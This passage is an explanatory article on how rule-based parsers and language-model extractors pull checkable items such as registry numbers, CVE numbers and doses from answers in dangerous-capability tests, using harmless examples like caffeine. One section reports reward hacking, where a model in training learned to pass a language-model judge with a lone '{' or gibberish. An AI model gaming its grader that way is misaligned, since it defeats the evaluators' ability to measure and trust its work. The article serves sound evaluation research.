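# Language-model extractors and rule-based parsers for hazardous answers

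## What is extracted from a hazardous answer, and why does the extractor matter?

A dangerous-capability test measures how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing groups run these tests before a model's release. The tester gives the *model under test* questions or tasks, collects its answers and turns them into a score. The score influences decisions about which safeguards the model needs and who may use it.

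Many of the answers are ordinary prose, which can't be checked directly against a chemical registry, a sequence database or a catalogue of software flaws. A program called an *extractor* first has to pull out items that can be looked up, such as a compound name, a registry number or a vulnerability number. A *rule-based parser* is an extractor that uses hand-written patterns, grammars and dictionaries and gives the same output for the same input. A *language-model extractor* is a prompted or fine-tuned language model that reads the answer and writes out the fields. Rules are exact, but they miss wording that nobody foresaw. Language models handle untidy prose better, but they may return something that isn't in the text, correct a mistake in it, or refuse to process it.

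### Where the free text comes from

Some tests avoid prose answers. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of when models refuse biology questions, notes that tests of biological knowledge often use multiple choice, so the extractor only has to find a letter. One of the two formats in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) requires the model to accept or refuse a task and give reasons from a fixed vocabulary, so the grader only has to compare tokens. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) prefer to have software check what the model made. In one task, the model writes a script to operate a laboratory robot, and the automatic grader checks whether the code runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are correct.

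All of these formats limit what the model may say, but a person seeking help would not face that limit. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, a methods paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that short questions with one right answer measure existing knowledge and reveal little about whether a model could guide somebody through an experiment. Their own tasks call for complete instructions, and they expect a good answer to exceed 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with roughly 300 for a conventional question. Other testers mix the formats. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 includes both open-ended tests of laboratory troubleshooting and closed-ended knowledge questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes an open-response test of biology that only a handful of specialists know.

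Graders want checkable fields because judgments about prose are inconsistent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes language-model judges that sometimes graded equivalent answers differently or accepted substantively different answers as correct. The developers dropped the training questions on which this happened. Two graders can argue at length about whether a paragraph shows an understanding of a compound, but they can check in seconds whether a registry lists a given number, and software can repeat that check thousands of times.

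### Extraction, verification and grading

Scoring an answer takes three steps. *Extraction* identifies what the answer said, *verification* checks whether it is true, and *grading* assesses how much capability it shows. Suppose a model writes that table salt melts at 80 °C. The extractor should return 80 °C. The verifier compares that with the reference value, about 801 °C, and marks it false. The grader then decides whether the mistake would have mattered to someone who followed the answer.

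Published pipelines often combine extraction and scoring. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and described each as a chain of stages: dataset, prompt, inference, extraction and scoring, and aggregation. Extraction and scoring share a stage, although the researchers recorded the rule for each separately. In their own standardised pipeline, one language model with a fixed prompt does both jobs, and it may accept two names for the same hacking group as equivalent. This is sensible for someone who needs only a final mark, but it makes it harder to find out why a mark looks wrong.

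*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automatic scoring on general benchmarks, distinguishes two ways a regular expression (a pattern describing the shape of a string) can fail. Extraction fails when the pattern recovers nothing from the answer, while comparison fails when the pattern recovers the right text but that text doesn't match the answer key. A tester can tell these failures apart only if the pipeline stores the extracted text.

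Verification also has problems that no extractor can fix. Berriche and colleagues found a public record of a software flaw with two official severity ratings. The benchmark's answer key matched one, and most of the models gave the other. An extractor that copies a model's rating exactly has worked correctly in this case, whichever official rating is right.

*Long-Form Tasks* shows the drawback of merging everything into one judgement. Pencharz and colleagues had a language model, the autograder, score each answer from 0 to 10 against an expert rubric. When human experts re-marked a small sample of the answers that the autograder had called feasible, they downgraded more than 70% of them. In the case study, on the genetic modification of petunias, the rubric required answers to name the vector (the DNA carrier), but many proposed a generic one and the autograder tended to accept it. A separate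 extraction step with a field for the vector's name would have left that field visibly empty. The researchers also report that the autograder could not check facts and occasionally hallucinated information that was not in the answer. The models date from 2024 and current ones may well grade better, but a single score still hides this kind of leniency.

### The kinds of item

*Scientific Agents* (2026) uses deterministic rules, with no model as judge, to grade a set of biology problems called BioMysteryBench. The rules had to handle many forms of answer, including aliases, exact sets of identifiers, key-value pairs, ordered sequences and numeric ranges. The paper excludes three problems because the rules could not handle their reference answers, which were large tables with many columns.

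Names in prose are easy to find if a dictionary lists them, but one substance may have a dozen names. Caffeine is also called theine, guaranine and 1,3,7-trimethylxanthine, and it is the active ingredient of several branded tablets. Hacking groups also have aliases. APT28 and Fancy Bear, for example, are the same group. Systematic chemical names can also contain commas, so a rule that splits lists at commas will break 1,3,7-trimethylxanthine into three pieces.

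An *identifier* is a string meant to pick out exactly one thing. Many have a fixed format. A CAS registry number, the standard number for a chemical substance, has three groups of digits joined by hyphens, and a CVE number, which labels a publicly known software flaw, has a year and a serial number. A parser can find either with a short pattern, but a string in the right format can still refer to the wrong thing or to nothing. Registry numbers end in a check digit that exposes many errors, but CVE numbers have no check digit.

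Where a parser looks in an answer can matter as much as the pattern it looks for. Berriche and colleagues applied two published rules to the same stored answers to find a CVSS vector, a coded rating of a flaw's severity. One rule searched only the final line, and the other took the last vector anywhere in the answer. The rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found a vector. In one such case, the model gave the correct vector and then added unrelated text, so the final-line rule found nothing.

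Structure strings and biological sequences are long, and every character matters. SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of text, so caffeine can appear as `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`. The small alphabet makes such a string easier to match with a pattern, and chemistry software can tell whether two different strings describe the same molecule. Much of the difficulty comes from layout, because a model may break a sequence over several lines, number the lines or put spaces between blocks. An extractor may remove that layout but should change nothing else, since one altered letter can make a valid string describe a different molecule or none.

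A quantity needs a number, a unit and the thing measured, but in prose these may appear in separate sentences, and the number may contain no digits, as in "half a gram". Digits can also be ambiguous. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of multilingual mathematics tests, examined a widely available scoring pattern that takes the last number after a set phrase and assumes that a full stop marks the decimals. In German, "1.500" normally means fifteen hundred, so reading it as an English decimal makes it too small by a factor of a thousand. Taking the first number can also fail. *Scientific Agents* reports a grader that rejects a correct test answer because its rule parses only the first number it finds.

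Ordered steps are probably the hardest kind of content to extract, because the extractor must recover how the steps relate as well as the steps themselves. "Pour the water over the coffee, which you have already ground" mentions the pouring first, although the grinding happens first. Instructions also contain optional steps, repetitions and references back ("do the same again"). A rule can compare two ordered lists, but a person or program must first make them. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, built an autograder for laboratory protocols at the research institute RAND. It matched human experts in preliminary checks, but the researchers named the sequence of steps as one of the problems they had yet to solve in their rubrics.

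### A worked example: caffeine

The following answer is invented, and it concerns a legal stimulant that most adults consume.

> The stimulant in Vivarin is caffeine, registry number 58-80-2. Each tablet contains one hundred milligrams, no, rather two hundred milligrams.

Vivarin is an American brand of caffeine tablet. Caffeine's registry number is 58-08-2, so the answer has two digits the wrong way round. The answer also withdraws its first figure for the dose. A faithful extractor should return this:

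| Words in the answer | Faithful output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vivarin | Product name: Vivarin | Linking the brand to its ingredient comes later |
| caffeine | Compound name: caffeine | Plain copy |
| 58-80-2 | Registry number: 58-80-2 | The slip stays, and verification will reject it |
| one hundred milligrams | Quantity: 100 mg, withdrawn | The answer took it back |
| two hundred milligrams | Quantity: 200 mg, current | Figures replace words; the value is unchanged |

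Turning "two hundred" into "200" is harmless if the output keeps the original words next to the figure. Turning 58-80-2 into 58-08-2 replaces the answer's number with the extractor's presumed correction, and doing this without marking the change is a *silent correction*. If the answer had given both doses in separate places without retracting either, the extractor should have returned both as current and left the contradiction for the grader.

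Recall and precision measure how well an extractor performs. *Recall* is the share of the items in the answers that the extractor finds. *Precision* is the share of the items it returns that are right, meaning faithful to the answer, whether or not the answer is true. The caffeine answer contains four items, not counting the withdrawn dose.

A parser might have a dictionary of compound names, a pattern for registry numbers and a pattern for digits followed by a unit. If it returns "caffeine" and "58-80-2" but misses the brand and the dose, its precision is 2/2, or 100%, and its recall is 2/4, or 50%. A language model might return all four items but write the registry number as 58-08-2, which makes its precision and recall both 3/4, or 75%. That is caffeine's real number, but it counts as an error because the answer gave 58-80-2. A third extractor might return all four items faithfully and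 add 100 mg as a current dose, which gives a recall of 4/4, or 100%, and a precision of 4/5, or 80%. These outputs are made up to show the arithmetic and are not evidence of how often real extractors err.

### What each error costs

When the extractor misses an item, the test understates the model's capability. If the task was to state the dose, the hypothetical parser above would cause the grader to fail a model that stated it. This error is alarming in a safety test because it can make a capable model look harmless.

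When an extractor repairs an error in an answer, the model gets credit for knowledge that it did not show. This raises the estimate of danger, but it also hides errors that the tester needs to see. A chemist would probably notice and correct the swapped digits in 58-80-2, whereas a novice would look the number up and fail to find the compound. How much a model helps a novice therefore depends partly on such errors. An *invented identifier*, a false or non-existent one that the extractor reports but the answer never contained, lowers the estimate of danger if the grader counts it as the model's error.

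The choice of extractor can change a result substantially. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37% for one frozen set of mathematics answers under three extraction rules. Much smaller differences can matter in safety evaluations. Anthropic treats an end-to-end score above 0.80 on its long-form virology tasks as notable, and its model Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of the two tasks. A slightly different reading of the answers could move that score below the threshold.

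### How little direct evidence exists

No published study appears to have run both kinds of extractor over the same hazardous answers and counted each one's errors, probably partly because laboratories have good reason to keep such answers private. Laboratories also describe their grading only briefly. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for details of its long-form tasks, and says that some criteria in a DNA-design test vary between models because of the grading protocol. In guidance on an earlier step, writing the questions, the AI Security Institute says that a loosely worded question may lead an automated grader to mark down an answer that gives only the requested name. Even open benchmarks are incompletely documented. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 pipeline settings from the documentation alone.

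Their audit comes closest to the missing comparison. It compares different rules on identical answers, which isolates the effect of the extractor. However, they changed the prompts and generation settings when they moved to a language-model extractor, so the new extractor's contribution to the resulting shift in scores is unknown. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares both regular expressions and a language-model judge with 1,200 human judgements, and uses the comparison to justify relying on the judge. But its questions come from harmless tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, and each prompt requested a standard closing phrase. The judge also marks answers against a key, which is more than extraction.

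The evidence on the two kinds of extractor therefore comes mostly from neighbouring fields: grading mathematics, mining chemical and medical texts, and analysing threat reports, in which security companies describe attacks. The texts in these fields differ from hazardous answers in important ways. A mathematics answer usually ends in a single value. Journal articles are edited, and they seldom state a dose and then correct it in the same sentence. Threat reports are more like hazardous answers because they contain aliases and vulnerability numbers within a narrative, but the professionals who write them mostly copy identifiers from a source, while a model under test may be producing them from memory.

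## How do rule-based parsers work, and which answers do they miss?

A rule-based parser usually combines several small tools. Patterns find strings with a fixed format, dictionaries find names, grammars turn systematic chemical names into structures, and a normaliser converts quantities to common units. These tools fail on different inputs, so a recall figure for "rules" means little unless the reader knows which tool produced it.

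### Patterns for fixed-shape identifiers

A regular expression describes a string piece by piece. CAS, the organisation that assigns registry numbers, allows two to seven digits in the first group, two in the second and one in the third. A parser can match this format with `\b\d{2,7}-\d{2}-\d\b`. `\d` stands for any digit, the braces give the number of digits allowed, and `\b` marks the edge of a word, so a match cannot start or stop inside a longer run of digits. The parser searches the answer and returns every stretch of text that fits the pattern.

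This pattern matches 58-80-2, the mistaken number in the caffeine answer above, and copies it exactly. It misses "58 80 2" and numbers written with non-breaking hyphens, which look like ordinary hyphens but are a different character. A developer who notices the problem can add these variants in a minute, but until then the parser will return an empty field for an answer that looks clear. The pattern also returns strings that are not registry numbers, such as a date written 2026-10-7.

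Patterns should do best on the identifiers in cybersecurity answers. A file hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, has a fixed number of characters (64 for the common SHA-256 type). A numeric internet address has four numbers separated by dots, and CVE numbers also follow a fixed format. Writers don't reword these strings, so a pattern should find nearly all of them, except those that a line break splits or the writer disguises. For instance, security writers often put brackets around the dots in an address so that readers don't click on it by accident.

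When rules search for strings with a fixed format, their weakness is irrelevant matches. A software version such as 10.2.0.1 has the same format as an internet address. A string of 40 hexadecimal characters may identify a file or a revision in a code repository. An answer may mention a vulnerability number only to explain that it doesn't apply. The recall of rules depends on how much freedom a writer has in expressing the item, so it isn't always low. These expectations are based on the format of the strings, not on measured rates.

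### The check digit in a registry number

CAS happens to use caffeine's number, 58-08-2, as its own example of a registry number. Wambaugh, in *CAS.checksum*, the documentation of a function for the R programming language, describes how to calculate the check digit. Start with the digit just before the check digit and move left, multiplying the digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Add the results. The last digit of the sum must equal the check digit. For caffeine:

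8×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 52

The sum and the number both end in 2. For the mistaken 58-80-2, the sum is 0×1 + 8×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 60, so the last digit should be 0 and the check rejects the number.

A wrong digit changes the sum by the difference between the wrong and correct digits, times the multiplier at that position. The check misses the error only if that product is a multiple of 10. This cannot happen with a multiplier of 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the check catches every single-digit error at those positions. With an even multiplier, the check misses an error if the digits differ by exactly five. With a multiplier of 5, it misses an error if they differ by any even number.

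| Number | What changed | Sum | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58-08-2 | Nothing (caffeine) | 52 | Passes |
| 58-09-2 | 8 became 9 | 53 | Fails |
| 58-80-2 | Two neighbours swapped | 60 | Fails |
| 58-58-2 | 0 became 5 | 62 | Passes, wrongly |
| 7647-14-5 | Nothing (table salt) | 115 | Passes |
| 7447-14-5 | 6 became 4 | 105 | Passes, wrongly |

Caffeine's registry number, 58-08-2, has five digits, each with nine possible wrong values, so 45 single-digit errors are possible. The check detects all but two of them, 58-58-2 and 08-08-2. A stricter pattern would exclude the second because registry numbers don't normally start with a zero. Table salt has a longer number in which one digit is multiplied by 5, and the check misses four of the nine possible errors in that digit. The check also detects every swap of two different neighbouring digits before the check digit, because the swap changes the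 sum by the difference between the digits, which is never a multiple of 10.

About one in ten arbitrary strings of the right shape will pass the checksum by chance. The date 2026-10-7 fails because its sum is 40, which requires a final digit of 0. A correct number for the wrong substance always passes, such as ethanol's 64-17-5 given as caffeine's. The parser should also keep the strings that fail, so that the grader still sees mistakes such as 58-80-2.

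### Dictionaries and grammars for names

A dictionary lookup compares the words of an answer with a list of known names. *Recognition of chemical entities*, a study of methods for finding chemicals in scientific text, tested lists taken from several databases. The list from PubChem, a very large public collection, found 59.0% of the chemical mentions (its recall), but only 17.4% of its matches were correct (its precision). The list from ChEMBL, a narrower database of biologically active molecules, had a precision of 87.9% and a recall of 18.7%. Many of the incorrect matches came from entries that are also ordinary words. Removing those entries raised PubChem's precision to 61.1% and lowered its recall by only about one percentage point.

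Even that list missed about two mentions in five. No list can hold every systematic name, because chemists build these names from parts and can name a molecule that nobody has made. A grammar handles such names better. OPSIN, the Open Parser for Systematic IUPAC Nomenclature, is a free program that contains the naming rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*, a report from the institute that now hosts OPSIN's website, illustrates the program with a systematic name for caffeine, `1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione`.

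OPSIN first divides the name 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione into pieces that its grammar recognises. "Purine" is the parent, a double ring whose atoms have standard numbers. "Methyl" is a small carbon group, "tri" means there are three of them, and 1,3,7 gives their positions. "Dione" means two double-bonded oxygen atoms, and 2,6 gives their positions. The program arranges the pieces in a tree, starts from the ring, and applies each instruction in turn to a table of atoms and bonds. It can then write the structure as a SMILES string. OPSIN can handle the commas, which would defeat a crude list-splitting rule, because its grammar allows numbers and commas before "tri".

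OPSIN parses chemical names, so it can resolve names that appear in no database, according to the documentation of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific software. *How to crack a SMILES* describes a program that consults several services to find a structure, and OPSIN is the only one of them that parses the name. OPSIN also handles different naming styles. The examples on its website include `(2H6)propan-2-one`, `acetone-d6` and `hexadeuterioacetone`, three names for the same isotope-labelled acetone that would each need a separate entry in a dictionary.

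When OPSIN cannot parse a name, it returns a failure and a message. *STOUT V2.0*, a paper on a neural model that writes chemical names from structures, lists some of the model's names that OPSIN could not turn back into structures. One message reads "Could not find the atom with locant 18" (a locant is a position number). This is much more useful than a blank field because it shows which part of the name caused the failure.

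OPSIN needs a name that a separate step has already extracted from the sentence. If that step stops too early and passes on only "sodium" from "sodium chloride", OPSIN will produce the wrong structure however good its grammar is. Brand names such as Vivarin don't describe a chemical structure, so they need a dictionary. A phrase like "the stimulant we discussed earlier" needs a system that can work out what it refers to, which neither a parser nor a dictionary can do.

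### Quantities, and the changes that rules make

A unit normaliser converts number words to figures, looks up the unit's conversion factor in a table, and multiplies the two. "Two hundred milligrams" becomes 200 × 0.001 g, or 0.2 g, so software can match it to "200,000 micrograms". The method fails when the answer contains "half a tablet" without the tablet's strength, or "the same amount again", or when the unit is two sentences away from the number.

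Normalising text can change its meaning. One common step, *case folding*, treats capital and small letters as the same. *Bridging worlds*, a paper on software for naming sugar chains, describes a dictionary lookup that ignores capitals and spaces. This is reasonable for a lookup because "LacNAc" and "lacnac" can only mean the same thing. Applied to a whole answer, the same step would turn 5 mM, a concentration, into 5 mm, a length. It would also corrupt SMILES strings, in which a small letter marks an atom in an aromatic ring.

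Some rules also correct spelling. *Graph isomorphism-based algorithm for cross-checking chemical and crystallographic descriptions* describes clean-up rules that run before OPSIN reads the names in crystallography files. They strip surrounding quotation marks and final full stops, remove endings that give the proportions of a mixture, and replace "napthalen" with "naphthalen". This is sensible for cross-checking a database, but in a capability test an unrecorded spelling change would be a silent correction, whether a rule or a language model made it. Unlike a language model, the rule makes the same change every time, and a tester can read it in the code, switch it off and run the answers again.

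### Pipelines with trained parts

The larger chemical text-mining systems are rarely entirely rule-based. ChemicalTagger, an older tool for reading chemistry papers, uses a component called OSCAR to find chemical names. OSCAR can match a name to a structure by dictionary lookup or through OPSIN, but one of its methods for finding names is a small statistical model, which also provides a confidence value.

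*OpenChemIE* (Fan, Qian and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit for collecting reactions from the text, tables and figures of journal articles. Trained models extract most of the information. The toolkit works in two stages and uses rules mainly in the second.

| Stage | Component | Task | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | MolDetect | Find drawings of molecules | Trained |
| Reading | MolCoref | Link drawings to their labels | Trained |
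| Reading | RxnScribe | Parse reaction diagrams | Trained |
| Reading | MolScribe | Turn a drawing into SMILES | Trained |
| Reading | ChemNER | Find chemical names in text | Trained |
| Reading | ChemRxnExtractor | Find reactions in text | Trained |
| Combining | R-group resolution | Fill in the variable parts of a structure | Algorithm |
| Combining | Condition alignment | Attach conditions described in text to the right structures | Algorithm |

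Fan and colleagues tested the system on 1,007 reactions from 78 figures, counting a reaction as correct only if every component was right. It reached an F1 score of 69.5%, where F1 is an average of precision and recall that falls closer to the lower of the two. Most mistakes came from misread molecules or characters, and only a few came from the algorithm for variable parts. The trained MolCoref model matched drawings with labels more accurately than earlier software that used hand-written rules.

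A model's typed answer usually has no figures, so a capability test would mainly use the two text models and the combining step. Both text models are trained, so a tester who calls such a pipeline "rule-based" because its last stage is deterministic will look for errors in that stage rather than in the trained models.

### What mathematics grading shows about recall

The best measurements of what rule-based parsers miss come from mathematics, where developers train models by reinforcement learning. After the model answers a problem, a program called a *verifier* both extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, and the model receives a reward if they match. The verifier's recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

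In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 8,000 answers, 2,000 for each of four sets of mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as matching the key or not. Two people checked 1,000 such labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on the answers from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They also tried the verifiers on general questions from fields such as physics and finance.

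| Verifier | Precision, mathematics | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | About 100% | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | About 100% | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 99% or more | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, is for VERL, the simplest of the three parsers, which mainly matches strings and cannot interpret mathematical notation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives a range of 86% to 93% for all three. The drop in recall on general science is much larger than the difference between the parsers. Huang and colleagues give π/4 and 45°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes", as examples of equivalent answers that rules fail to match. A good unit normaliser would fix the second pair, but somebody has to anticipate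 each such case.

Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. The Hugging Face verifier averaged 92% recall on answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models and did much better on answers from two weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems, whose answers take forms that the rules don't cover. This evidence comes from only four models, all well behind current systems. If the pattern holds elsewhere, safety tests that use rule-based parsers would underestimate the most capable models most.

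The proposed remedy is a hybrid verifier, in which rules check every answer and a language model rechecks only those the rules reject. Using a small 1.5-billion-parameter model for the second check raised recall by about three points on each mathematics set. Precision stayed at about 99% on three of the sets but fell from 98.8% to 95.4% on the hardest. Another model trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

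They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge, and it did better on the stored answers. But after about 450 rounds of using it to train another model, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers did not. The model in training had learned to give answers that the judge accepted, such as a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

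Huang and colleagues then gave 13 kinds of deceptive answer to a range of judges. One kind fooled a small mathematics model 77.9% of the time. Larger models were mostly harder to fool, though a 32-billion-parameter model still accepted 16.6% of that kind. Judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning resisted almost all of the deceptive answers. The rules had no comparable problem during training. A dangerous-capability test doesn't normally reward the model under test for getting past the extractor, and that kind of reward is what produced these tricks. The extractor still has the weakness, though, and a garbled answer can trigger it by accident.

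### Why rules reject correct answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied the answers rejected by a rule-based program called Prime Verifier. A DeepSeek model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. In a manual check of 200 of those 87,000, only one was wrong.

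The abstract of *TinyV* presents the figure as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones, which gives a very different impression of the verifier. The verifier wrongly rejected 87,000 of roughly a million answers, so its recall was around 90% at best. This fits what Huang and colleagues found.

The most common cause of errors was natural language in either the answer or the key. Formatting came next, such as a missing space, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors into 31 subcategories, which suggests how many rules a developer would have to write. Because a model did the sorting, the exact proportions are less reliable than the overall count. Like the hybrid above, their solution uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules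 reject.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the rules without using a model's answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently. Any rejection of a rewrite must therefore be an error, so nobody has to judge it. Four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, which is also the Hugging Face verifier in the study by Huang and colleagues. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs.

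Xin scored each program only on the kinds of rewriting it is advertised as handling, so the four percentages aren't based on exactly the same rewrites. They also don't predict scores on real answers, which contain some of these variations far more often than others. Under its default setting, Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites, but in the study by Huang and colleagues it accepted 93% of a real model's correct answers.

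For that default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures. For example, the program accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the problem is untidy string handling and that most of it is easy to fix. The share is that high partly because about half of the rewrites in the test changed spaces or punctuation. The program rejected 37.2% of those, and 37.5% of the much smaller number that involved sets. Handling full stops correctly would therefore prevent many of the failures, but not all of them.

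One of the four programs failed in another way. It could not parse 12.7% of the rewrites and returned no verdict on them, but every verdict it did return was correct. If a pipeline recorded these crashes as wrong answers, a tester would look for the fault in the comparison instead of the parsing.

The same program also accepted wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. Xin found that it rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. This tolerance is reasonable for a melting point, but it would cause serious errors with identifiers, since the serial numbers 12345 and 12346 differ by less than 0.01% and may refer to unrelated software flaws. Parsers should compare identifiers as text, even when the identifiers contain only digits.

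### From short answers to long technical prose

In most of this work, the location of the answer was already marked for the parser. Xu and colleagues kept only answers in which the model had put its result in a typesetting command that draws a box, so their figures measure how well rules compare two answers, not how well rules find an answer in a paragraph. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) lists answers embedded in explanatory text among those that rule-based checkers may reject. In Xin's audit, which gives a limited measure of this effect, three of the programs accepted only 28.2%, 39.6% and 48.9% of correct answers preceded by the words "The answer is". Xin doesn't count these rejections as faults because not all the programs are meant to handle surrounding text, but hazardous answers consist largely of such text.

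The mathematics results probably underestimate how well rule-based parsers would do on some items, such as registry numbers. Many of the rejections happened because the program could not tell that two expressions had the same value. An extractor that copies a registry number doesn't have to make that comparison, and a pattern will find the number anywhere in the answer if it is written in its usual form. Names, quantities and steps are more like the general-science questions, where answers vary in wording and recall fell to between 35% and 58%. Of these results, those figures are the closest guide to technical prose, though the program was still checking only one answer to one question.

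The very high precision of mathematics verifiers is the result least likely to carry over to hazardous answers. A mathematics verifier compares what it extracts with an answer key, and a wrongly extracted string will hardly ever match the key, so nearly everything it accepts is correct. An extractor working through a long answer has no key to check against. It returns the dose that the writer later withdrew, the compound that the writer advises against, and the version number that looks like an internet address. All of these are copied accurately from the answer, but a pattern alone cannot identify which of them the writer recommends.

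## How much more do language models find in messy prose?

A language-model extractor reads the whole answer before it fills in any field, so it can use one sentence to interpret another. This should help where patterns fail, such as in telling a withdrawn dose from a current one. Most published comparisons find that language models recover more than rules. The gain ranges from very large to negative, depending on how freely the writer could word the text and how much work went into the rules.

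### How a language-model extractor works

A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on all the text before it. To use a general-purpose model as an extractor, a developer writes a *prompt* containing the answer, an instruction to pull out certain items and usually a *schema*, a list of the fields' names and types. The model returns the fields in JSON, a text format that ordinary software can read. In *From Text to Insight*, a tutorial review of chemical data extraction, Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues (2024) advise setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token and gives nearly the same output each time.

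Baig, Khattak and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations*, used such a prompt to collect recipes for inks used in a type of solar cell. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, up to 3,000 characters of an article at a time and asked for eleven fields, including the solvents, the concentration and the stirring time. They instructed the model to return "null" for anything it could not determine and to ignore solutions meant for other layers of the device.

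A *zero-shot* prompt has no worked examples, and a *few-shot* prompt has a few. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues suggest including examples with some empty fields to show the model that it may leave a field blank.

Software can also force the output into the right format. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (128,256 tokens for Llama 3). *Constrained decoding* rules out the tokens that would break the schema. If a field must be true or false, the program compares only those two tokens. If it must be a number, the program allows digits and a single decimal point. Ordinary code can write the brackets and field names, so the model supplies only the contents.

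Instead of prompting a large model, developers can *fine-tune* a small one by continuing its training on texts paired with the correct output. The review estimates that fine-tuning takes days and between a hundred and a few thousand examples, whereas a first zero-shot prompt takes minutes. Rule-based pipelines for chemistry often took months to build, and developers had to spend that time again for each new use.

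### What a schema guarantees

When a schema requires a number, constrained decoding ensures that the field receives one, but not that it matches the number in the text. Chen, Xu and Cheng (2026), in *From unstructured to structured*, warn that models tend to turn "~400 °C" into "400 °C", which fits a numeric field but loses the writer's uncertainty. They also warn that a model may copy a value correctly but attach it to the wrong experimental conditions.

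A model may also fill in a field when the text gives no value for it. *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering* describes a test on 135 Japanese radiology reports about lung cancer. The model got the tumour size wrong in 36 of them. In 23 of those, the report gave no size, and 22 of the outputs contained a false one.

A tester who checks only for valid JSON can miss poor extraction, and forcing a model to follow the format can make extraction worse. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026) had models read 1,342 Portuguese heart reports and extract two measures of how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. MedLlama, a medical model, returned unusable output for every report until the researchers constrained its format. With the constraint and a zero-shot prompt, it found 0.1%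 of the measurements. GPT-OSS had no trouble with the format, but constraining it lowered its recall from 88.4% to 80.3% and its precision from 87.1% to 65.7%.

### Why models find more

The following instructions are invented and describe a familiar kitchen experiment.

> You need baking soda and vinegar. Put a tablespoon of the first in a bowl. Pour in the second reagent, about half a cup. Actually, make that a quarter of a cup, or it will overflow. Any brand of bicarb will do.

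A simple parser with a short dictionary and a pattern for digits followed by a unit would find "baking soda" and "vinegar" and little else.

| Words in the answer | What they mean | Why the parser misses it |
|---|---|---|
| a tablespoon of the first | Baking soda, 1 tablespoon | The name is in an earlier sentence, and the amount has no digits |
| the second reagent | Vinegar | The phrase refers back to a list |
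| about half a cup | Vinegar, roughly 0.5 cup, withdrawn | The amount is in words, and the next sentence cancels it |
| a quarter of a cup | Vinegar, 0.25 cup, current | The sentence doesn't name the substance |
| bicarb | Baking soda | The dictionary lacks this synonym |

A developer could write a rule for any one of these rows, but the next answer will have different ones. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues call this problem "death by 1000 cuts". It also occurs in technical writing. Baig and colleagues found that articles refer to a single ingredient, methylammonium iodide, as MAI, MeNH₃I, CH₃NH₃I and MA iodide. A language model has probably seen all of these forms in training and can connect them without a list of synonyms.

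An extractor that returns "vinegar" for "the second reagent" has interpreted the answer instead of copying it. As with number words, the output should also include the original phrase.

### A small model trained to find answers

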